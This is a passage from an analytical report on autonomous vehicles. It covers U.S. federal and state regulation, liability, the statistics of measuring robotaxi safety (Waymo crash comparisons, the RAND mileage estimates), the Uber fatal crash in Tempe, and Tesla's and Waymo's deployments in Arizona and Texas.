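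NHTSA has moved faster than Congress. In September 2026 the agency said it had begun work on eight rules within a year, but the old standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). By the end of July it had proposed changes to the standards on brakes, gear shifting, tire labels, and windshield wiping and defrosting, and announced plans to revise those on mirrors, lighting, dashboard controls, stability control and sun visors. The brake proposal would remove the requirement for a pedal but keep the required stopping performance. Once all these changes are complete, manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

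The same announcement included an interim rule that allows exemptions to cover vehicles built before the grant, which matters to a company like Zoox with a demonstration fleet already on the street. NHTSA was also reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no driver aboard.

On the present schedule, makers will probably be allowed to leave out the pedals well before they have to meet a federal standard for how their cars drive. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for such a standard, which would take the work into the middle of 2029. Morrison wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but to meet that target the agency would have to write them before the consortium is done.

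Understaffing may cause some of the federal delay. Smith told the senators that workers at a single McDonald's would easily outnumber NHTSA's automated driving team, and that recent cuts had devastated its expertise. He also said the agency had routinely missed deadlines set by Congress before the cuts. If he is right, hiring more engineers and lawyers might speed up exemptions as much as relaxing the rules would.

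### The patchwork complaint

Developers have complained for years that every state has its own rules. CSIS counted 38 states with laws on automated vehicles by May 2021 and warned that makers could not reach economies of scale if they had to build and program cars differently for each state. NHTSA made a similar complaint in July 2026, blaming a "patchwork regulatory landscape" for stifling innovation. Those who share this complaint usually want preemption, the rule by which valid federal law displaces conflicting state or local law.

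Federal law already preempts state rules on much of a car's design. Where a federal standard exists, a state may not set a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. But there is no federal standard for automated driving, so there is little federal law that a state's rules on driving could conflict with. The bills would restrict the states before NHTSA has written any rules to replace theirs.

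Smith calls legislation of this kind "a problem in search of a problem". He points out that states, unlike the federal government, can take an unsafe driver off the road, and that their juries push makers to improve when federal standards fall behind. He also thinks communities that can restrict the cars are less likely to turn against them altogether. Because rules differ between states, companies can choose between them. Some prefer California for its certainty and others Texas for its flexibility, while Waymo has embraced both.

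Smith doubts that preemption would bring certainty either, and the history of the existing Act supports him. The Act looks simple, but the Supreme Court was still working out its effect on lawsuits decades after it passed. In 2000 the Court ruled that a crash victim could not win damages over a missing airbag, because the federal standard let makers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. In 2011 it allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, even though the standard had let makers choose a lap belt. Smith also lists a dozen questions that the 2026 bill leaves open, including who counts as a "manufacturer", whether a state could require the equivalent of a driving license, and whether a state could still apply ride-hailing rules to a company that runs its own robotaxis.

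For most of the country, CSIS's prediction that a patchwork of state rules would make the market unworkable looks exaggerated. Waymo's 15 cities are in eight states, and it did not need a different car for each state. Complying with state rules does take time and paperwork, which may burden smaller companies more than Waymo.

Smith's phrase is less convincing for states that forbid driverless service outright. If the cars are ready for Boston, a federal law overriding the Massachusetts rule would solve a real problem by bringing service sooner. Smith would reply that a community is entitled to refuse, but that is a disagreement about who should decide, not about what delays the cars. The 2026 bill might not allow driverless service in Boston anyway. One of Smith's twelve questions is whether a state could still require an attentive human to supervise every vehicle, as a clause in the bill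 seems to suggest. If it could, the bill would override many of the states' smaller rules but leave the most important one in place.

### Paying for crashes

A carmaker can owe damages for a car that met every federal standard, because the 1966 Act has a savings clause, a provision that preserves state law. Liability therefore fills some of the gap left by the missing federal standard for driving, but only after someone has been hurt.

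A carmaker's liability for a single crash can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one and seriously injuring the other. A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

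This case gives some support to the claim that makers pay more than the cost of the harm they cause, which must be true for liability to be a barrier separate from unreliability. But it is only one case, and it involved driver assistance with a human at the wheel. Companies can also reduce the risk of punishment by behaving better, without changing the car. Smith notes that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, until an independent expert recovered it from the vehicle.

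Other victims may never reach a jury because they have agreed to private arbitration. The two people in the Tesla case could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts require it. Robotaxi companies can put similar terms in the agreement that a passenger accepts before riding, and the Supreme Court's reading of federal law limits states' power to restrict those terms. A company may therefore face more legal risk from a pedestrian its car hits than from a passenger injured in the same crash.

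CSIS warned in 2021 that uncertainty over who is liable could raise insurance premiums for makers and consumers. A robotaxi service has less of this uncertainty, because the company that operates the car usually also supplies its driving system and is the obvious one to sue. Fear of damages may still lead a cautious developer to avoid snow or freeways. But Tesla still put the Cybercab into service less than seven months after the judge upheld the verdict.

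## How reliable a driverless car must be, and how that is measured

The federal government sets no limit on how often a driverless car may fail, so each developer has to choose one and find out whether its car meets it. This is hard to find out because human drivers crash so rarely. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used American rates of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one reported crash every 526,000 miles, or more than 40 years of driving for an average license holder, and one death every 92 million miles.

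Tesla's supervised system might take its owner 10,000 miles without a serious mistake, but that is only about a fiftieth of the distance between reported crashes. The human at the wheel also catches errors before they cause crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers. The computer and a trained employee achieved that rate together, and the computer alone might have done much worse.

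### Rare failures in ordinary traffic

Engineers usually find the most frequent faults first, because those turn up every week in testing. The remaining faults are each rare, but there can be many of them. Suppose a system has 100 faults, each of which causes a crash once every 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will probably not encounter any particular one. Together they cause a crash every 100,000 miles, about five times the human rate. The engineers have to find most of them, and after each fix they need many more miles to check that it worked. This helps explain why Google's project took eleven years to reach driverless rides for the general public.

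Rare failures can occur in everyday driving, such as when following a bus. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser measurements. Few test miles would have exposed this mistake.

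### What disengagements measure

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves automated mode, usually because the safety driver takes over. California requires companies that test driverless cars there to report their disengagements and automated miles every year, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes. Ranking companies by how far their cars go between disengagements may be misleading.

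Most disengagements are harmless. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver can see that the pedestrian doesn't mean to cross, so they take over and keep going. This counts as a disengagement under the paper's definition, which is broader than California's, although the car slowed only as a precaution.

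Their paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. For each disengagement, Waymo simulated what its software would have done if the driver had not stepped in. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted, for example by braking. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements would not have led to contact. According to the simulations, the drivers prevented 29 contacts, in addition to the 18 that happened on the road.

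If those 29 were less than 0.1 percent of all disengagements, the safety drivers must have disengaged the system more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public the following year, although that rate alone would have made the system look far from ready. The 18 real contacts make the system look safer than it was, because they leave out the larger number that the drivers prevented. Waymo's simulated count is a better measure than either raw number, but it depends on the company's own model of how people react.

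A company can also lower its disengagement count without improving its car, by testing on easy streets or telling its safety drivers to wait longer before they step in. Waiting longer makes the testing more dangerous.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself on the road. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be confident at level $C$ that a system is no worse than the benchmark, we need a distance that a system exactly as bad as the benchmark would rarely cover by luck:

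$$(1-F)^n = 1-C$$

Because $F$ is tiny, this simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. That distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

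That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. The same method requires about 435 million miles if one death occurs and 578 million if two occur. Answering other questions requires far more driving.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
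| Its rate to within 20%, if that rate is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower, if the true rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up about 70 times as fast.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Only a large deployed fleet can drive enough miles to prove safety in terms of deaths, so a regulator that required this proof before release might never permit it. They recommended pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

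Before launch, developers therefore have to rely partly on simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each simulation with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but a set of human crashes can't include the mistakes that only a computer would make.

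Liu and colleagues propose that an outside body should test the cars in two ways. One test resembles a driving exam, with known situations such as another car cutting in. The other puts the system into simulated traffic where dangerous events happen far more often than in real life, then corrects for the difference. If the simulation makes a dangerous event 1,000 times as common, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The simulation could save billions of miles of driving, provided that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Liu and colleagues say that no systematic program of independent tests exists yet.

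### Waymo's record against human drivers

After launch, researchers can compare a fleet's real crashes with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, which covers Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They all worked for Waymo, but a scientific journal reviewed and published the study. Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of 80 percent, though this result was based on only about four Waymo crashes. The rate of crashes recorded by police was 55 percent lower.

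They reached no firm conclusion about crashes with any damage at all. Driverless operators had to report almost every scrape to NHTSA, whereas human drivers fail to report an estimated 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. One study used onboard instruments to record ride-hail cars in San Francisco and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. An estimate from the city's police records was 10.5, even after an adjustment for unreported crashes. Whether a robotaxi looks safe can therefore depend on which figure it is compared with.

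A later Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo now updates the comparison on its website. Through June 2026, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
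|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Someone in the crash reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag | An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. They imply about three crashes with serious injuries, over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58.

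The benchmark comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets but not freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower. Waymo does not adjust the other two benchmarks, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

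The robotaxi and human crash rates both count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so a robotaxi that also crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers if its rate were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

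Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48 percent lower, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it. In the 2020 paper, 14 of the 18 real contacts were another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, and described sudden, needless braking as one possible cause. Waymo's injury figures suggest a lower rate than that of human drivers, but they cover one company and leave out minor bumps.

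Waymo's advantage over human drivers differs between cities mostly because the human crash rate differs. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix, it had 0.56, which was 71 percent fewer than the benchmark of 1.95.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25 million miles, claims for property damage were 88 percent lower than for human-driven cars in general, and claims for bodily injury were 92 percent lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives reductions of 86 and 90 percent against the latest generation of human-driven cars, so most of Waymo's advantage can't come from newer cars with better safety equipment. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, which can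 be missing, but they do depend on who seems to be liable, so they probably leave out many crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo.

The best outside check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the companies' crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury result almost matches Waymo's own, so the company's choice of methods probably doesn't explain the low injury rate. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the original reports.

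IIHS found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco, 35 percent. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The San Francisco result may partly reflect how police there record crashes. In the data Kusano and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the human-driven vehicles in San Francisco's crash records were in injury crashes, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. This suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

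Nobody can yet make the same comparison for Waymo's rivals, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. The evidence therefore covers only Waymo's cars, and we can't assume that other companies' robotaxis have the same record.

### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026) reported in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that Waymo's figures had not convinced several researchers. Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer who proposed the independent tests, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. He wanted controlled experiments that accounted for weather and road conditions. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happen. The IIHS study, published six months later, meets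 part of Liu's objection but not his request for experiments.

Liu also thought the comparison unfair because Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. This is a weak objection to the comparison, since Waymo's benchmark already excludes freeways and allows for location, but it is a good reason not to assume that the same results would hold on freeways. They may not hold in snow either, because Waymo says neither its data nor the benchmark includes an appreciable amount of driving in snow.

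Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars are empty for about half their miles in California. If a taxi and a robotaxi each carry one passenger half the time, the taxi averages 1.5 occupants, including the driver, and the robotaxi 0.5. He would therefore expect a robotaxi to do a third as much harm to its occupants as a taxi, even if it crashed as often.

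This effect is real but too small to explain the results. Even if everyone hurt had been riding in the robotaxi, having a third as many occupants would cut injuries by about two-thirds, less than the 82 percent Waymo reports. Many of the injured are outside the car, and Waymo had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo also notes that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

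The benchmark is also an average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test how well its system avoids collisions. It has not calculated a crash rate for real sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Software updates are a more serious problem. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its system, and Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because new software could be much worse. Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have caused the school-bus failures that led to a Waymo recall in December 2025. Waymo replied that it tests every major update on real roads and in simulation before release.

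Koopman is right that an old version's record cannot prove a new version safe. But if the mile count restarted with every major update, perhaps no version would drive far enough to prove anything about its death rate. The combined record is better evidence about the company than about any one version. If crash rates stay low through many updates, Waymo's process for approving updates is probably sound.

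### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at deaths instead. In its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo had been in two fatal crashes, though it was not directly responsible for either. By this measure Waymo looks worse than human drivers, with one fatal crash every 64 million miles, compared with one death about every 80 million miles for American drivers.

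Two crashes are too few to tell. At the human rate, Waymo would have expected $127/80 \approx 1.59$ fatal crashes over that distance. If such crashes happen independently, the chance of two or more is

$$1 - e^{-1.59}(1 + 1.59) \approx 0.47$$

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have done this badly or worse about 47 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's true rate runs from 0.15 to about 4.5 times the human rate.

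The two numbers also measure different things. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, but Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. One of the two crashes in Waymo's count involved seven cars in San Francisco. If researchers counted human drivers' fatal crashes in the same way, the human rate would be higher and Waymo would compare better.

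Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that the company had not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. For now it groups them with serious injuries. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will need about 2 billion miles. Waymo added roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would take more than nine years to reach 2 billion, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. Waymo's cars very likely cause fewer injuries per mile than the average driver on the same streets, but whether they cause fewer deaths per mile is still unproven. Total deaths also depend on how much people travel.

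### When the whole fleet needs help

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights in part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. Smith explains that the cars had asked for remote assistance at the dark signals and that their requests overwhelmed the staff. Waymo said afterwards that it had designed for individual signals failing but had not considered a somewhat wider failure, and that it was now doing so.

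Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 cars needs help once every four hours and each request takes two minutes. About eight people, working constantly, can handle that. If a power cut makes every car ask for help once every five minutes, the company suddenly needs 400 people.

Human drivers make many mistakes at dark intersections, but they don't usually make the same one all at once. Cars in a fleet run the same software and depend on the same staff and phone networks, so one unexpected event can stop hundreds of them. Cummings describes an earlier case in which 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations center and caused a huge traffic jam.

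Crash rates are a poor guide to how a driverless fleet will handle a citywide emergency such as a blackout. The RAND formula treats each mile as an independent trial, but a blackout affects the whole fleet at once. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles but have been through very few citywide emergencies. Crash figures also leave out a stopped car that blocks an ambulance, unless someone hits it.

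The power cut showed that remote assistance is part of a robotaxi's reliability. Cummings argues that no company should call its cars safe without explaining how much "human babysitting" they receive. Waymo answers that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, found that its remote assistance followed industry best practices. But the journalist Junko Yoshida complained after the power cut that nobody outside the company seemed to know how many remote staff there were per car, or how much connection delay was acceptable.

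Waymo's low crash rates are real even if remote staff helped to achieve them, because passengers benefit from the car and the staff together. But those rates apply only while that help is available. A year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee had warned that driverless cars could fail at dark traffic signals, and that a power cut or heavy phone use could slow their contact with remote staff. Smith points out that the outage affected one part of one city, with only a couple of thousand driverless cars. An earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse, and could also cut off the phone network. Extra staff would be of little use then, so the cars need to be able to get through a dark intersection, or at least move out of the way, without help.

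## Places that allowed driverless cars early

Arizona and Texas are the best places to test the claim that law was the obstacle, because both allowed driverless cars years before any company offered the public a ride in one. The table compares them with Germany, which passed a national law in 2021, and with Wuhan, where Baidu started its largest Chinese service.

| Place | When the law allowed driverless operation | When service without a safety driver began | Gap |
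|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 in plain words, and arguably August 2015 | Waymo, October 2020 | 2 years 7 months, or 5 years 1 month |
| Texas, cars | September 2017 | Cruise, December 2022, on a small scale | 5 years 3 months |
| | | Waymo, March 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
| | | Tesla, January 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| Texas, trucks | September 2017 | Aurora, spring 2025 | About 7 years 8 months |
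| Germany | July 2021 | None for the general public by late 2025 | More than 4 years |
| Wuhan | August 2022 | Baidu, August 2022 | None |

A long gap between a place allowing driverless cars and a company deploying them there shows that the company wasn't waiting for the local law to change, but it could have been waiting for either a better system or a cheaper one.

### Arizona's orders and Waymo's progress

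Governor Doug Ducey signed Arizona's first executive order on self-driving cars in August 2015. The order told state agencies to support testing and operation. It also set up pilot programs in which a licensed operator had to monitor each vehicle and be able to direct it if it needed help. Product Liability Update, a law firm's blog, took this to require a licensed driver in the car, though the passage it quotes does not specify where the operator must be. Companies outside the pilot programs faced fewer rules. In December 2016 the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required no special permits and that "nothing in state law prevents testing autonomous vehicles".

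A second order, dated 1 March 2018, set rules for cars with nobody in them. A company had to state in writing that such a vehicle met all the requirements, and the vehicle had to stop or reach a safe state if its driving system failed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*. The state could suspend permission if a company broke the law. The order allowed driverless cars more clearly than before but added paperwork, and Phoenix New Times described it as a partial retreat from Ducey's "freewheeling policy". In 2021 the legislature wrote most of the order into statute, by 59 votes to none in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

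Waymo moved through the following steps around Phoenix while these rules were in force:

- In April 2017 it invited local residents to apply for free rides in minivans with safety drivers.
- In November 2017 it took the backup drivers out of some cars around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, as Said (2017), in *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous*, reported. At first an employee rode in the back.
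- In early 2018 the state gave it a permit to run a ride-hailing company, according to Smart Cities Dive.
- In December 2018 it began charging for rides, with safety drivers at the wheel.
- In 2019 it gave some driverless rides to a small group of early customers.
- In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to anyone within about 50 square miles of the suburbs.
- In 2022 it extended the driverless service to downtown Phoenix.

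Waymo removed its backup drivers four months before the second order, so uncertainty about the first order evidently did not stop it. After March 2018 it needed no further change in state law, but took more than two and a half years to open the driverless service to the public and another two years to reach downtown. The pandemic caused several months of the wait, because Waymo suspended its rides in March 2020.

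Waymo had been much more optimistic. Slashdot's *fully driverless cars could be months away* (2017) relayed a report, based on two anonymous sources, that the company was preparing a commercial service without safety drivers for that fall. The report also cited Phoenix's favorable weather as a reason for choosing the city. That November, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced that "fully self-driving cars are here". This was true of a few cars in one suburb, but the driverless service didn't open to the public for almost three more years.

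### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber moved its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona because of Arizona's law. In December 2016 it had put the cars on San Francisco's streets without applying for the permits that California required. California ordered them off the streets, and Uber announced the move the next day.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. At roughly 40 miles an hour, the car was then about 330 feet away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

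During those seconds, the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It never recognized her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) explains that they also had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's setup deactivated it whenever the computer was driving.

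The safety driver was meant to catch such errors, but she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transport accidents, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transportation department provided "insufficient oversight".

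Uber stopped its tests after the crash, and eight days later Ducey suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May and in 2020 sold its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Arizona took no action against developers other than Uber, and its 2021 statute kept the system of written statements. The NTSB called for stricter oversight, with a federal review of automated test vehicles before they could use public roads, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019).

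After fifteen months of nearly unrestricted testing, Uber's car still could not cope with a person crossing a road at night. Waymo already had cars with nobody at the wheel a few miles away under the same rules, so the law cannot explain the difference. But the law probably did affect safety, because if the state had asked how Uber supervised its drivers, it might have found the problem before someone died.

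### Texas opens its roads

In October 2015, Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in one of its pedal-free pods. Texas had no statute on self-driving cars until 2017, when the legislature passed one that let cars drive themselves without a licensed human operator and barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. The cars had to be able to obey traffic law, comply with federal standards, and have a recording device, registration and insurance. LegiScan's *TX SB2205* (2017) records votes of 31 to 0 in the Senate and 137 to 1 in the House. The act took effect that September, and the City of Austin still tells residents that Texas cities cannot regulate these vehicles.

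Waymo was slow to use the freedom that Texas law gave it. It closed its Austin office in 2019, moved the work to Phoenix and Detroit, and resumed testing in Austin only in 2023, under the same state law. A company waiting for permission has little reason to leave one of the few places that has already given it. Waymo may have left because it had the resources to develop only one service at a time, or because its system was not good enough to extend to other places.

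Texas tightened its rules in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department. The company must declare that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and can stop safely if the system fails, and it must give the police a plan for how emergency workers should deal with the vehicles. The department does not test how the vehicles drive, and it must approve any application that meets the requirements. It can restrict or suspend a vehicle whose operation has caused serious injury or is likely to, but it must first give the company time to correct the problem. Companies need the authorization from 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*.

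Driverless cars met less resistance than even some people who wanted them on the road quickly had expected. Caleb Watney, then a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, stressed how many people die each day without driverless cars. "I thought there would be a lot more pushback than we're seeing," he said, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars*. This was one analyst's impression, but someone with his views had good reason to notice obstruction.

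### Waymo and Tesla in Austin

Austin is an unusually good place to compare Waymo and Tesla, because both operate there under the same law, on the same streets and in the same weather. Waymo opened to the public in March 2025 with no safety drivers, and Tesla started that June with an employee in each car.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting driverless cars for years.

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | What happened |
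|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides with no supervision in Austin that June | Rides began in June with employees aboard; the first public rides without them came in January 2026 |
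| 2025 | A fleet of 500 by the end of the year | About 20 cars were running unsupervised in June 2026 |

In 2019 Musk said he was confident that regulators would approve Tesla's driverless cars somewhere by the following year, though not everywhere. Texas already allowed driverless cars, but the forecast failed because Tesla had no car that could drive without a human driver.

The last row comes from *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), which reported that Tesla had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register at the beginning of June, while Waymo had 577. Musk said he was waiting for a new version of Tesla's software before adding more. Cost probably doesn't explain the small fleet, since Tesla was using the Model Y, which it already mass-produces and can put into service for far less than Waymo spends to buy and equip a car. Federal design standards were not the problem either, because the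 Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew suddenly. By 22 July its cars had driven a little over 380,000 miles without supervision, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without supervisors in August. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla recorded 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard, more than in its first six months. The only recent change in Texas law was the authorization requirement, which made driverless service slightly harder to offer.

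Musk took the October figure as proof that Tesla had beaten Waymo, which had averaged 406,000 miles a week in the city. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, about seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000.

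Nobody outside Tesla knows exactly how many of its cars run with no one supervising inside. The available counts measure different things:

- On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register, against 1,321 for Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Registration does not mean that a car has begun carrying passengers.
- By the end of that month the register included 1,107 of Tesla's Cybercabs, but riders had seen only 518 of them on the road, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.
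- In early December an outside tracker put Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Some of those cars still have human supervisors.

Mileage gives another estimate. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars average about 1,000 miles each per week. If Tesla's cars drove as much, it would take between 500 and 600 of them to cover 558,000 miles. The number in December was probably higher, since Tesla had added Cybercabs in Dallas, but it is unlikely to have reached the full 1,300.

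The law has affected where Tesla operates. Its growth has been concentrated in Texas and Florida because they have fewer legal obstacles, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, and its cars around San Francisco carry human supervisors because of California's rules. But Waymo runs driverless cars in San Francisco under the same rules, so they hold Tesla back only because it has not yet met requirements that Waymo has. This makes the effect of California's law hard to separate from Tesla's readiness. Texas provides clearer evidence about readiness, because the law there required so little and Tesla still needed more than eight years.

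### Trucks between Dallas and Houston

The 2017 Texas act covered trucks as well as cars. Highways have no crosswalks and are fairly predictable, but a loaded truck needs much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors have to detect hazards farther ahead. Aurora first planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023, then postponed the launch to the end of 2024 and again to April 2025. Texas law did not change during that time.

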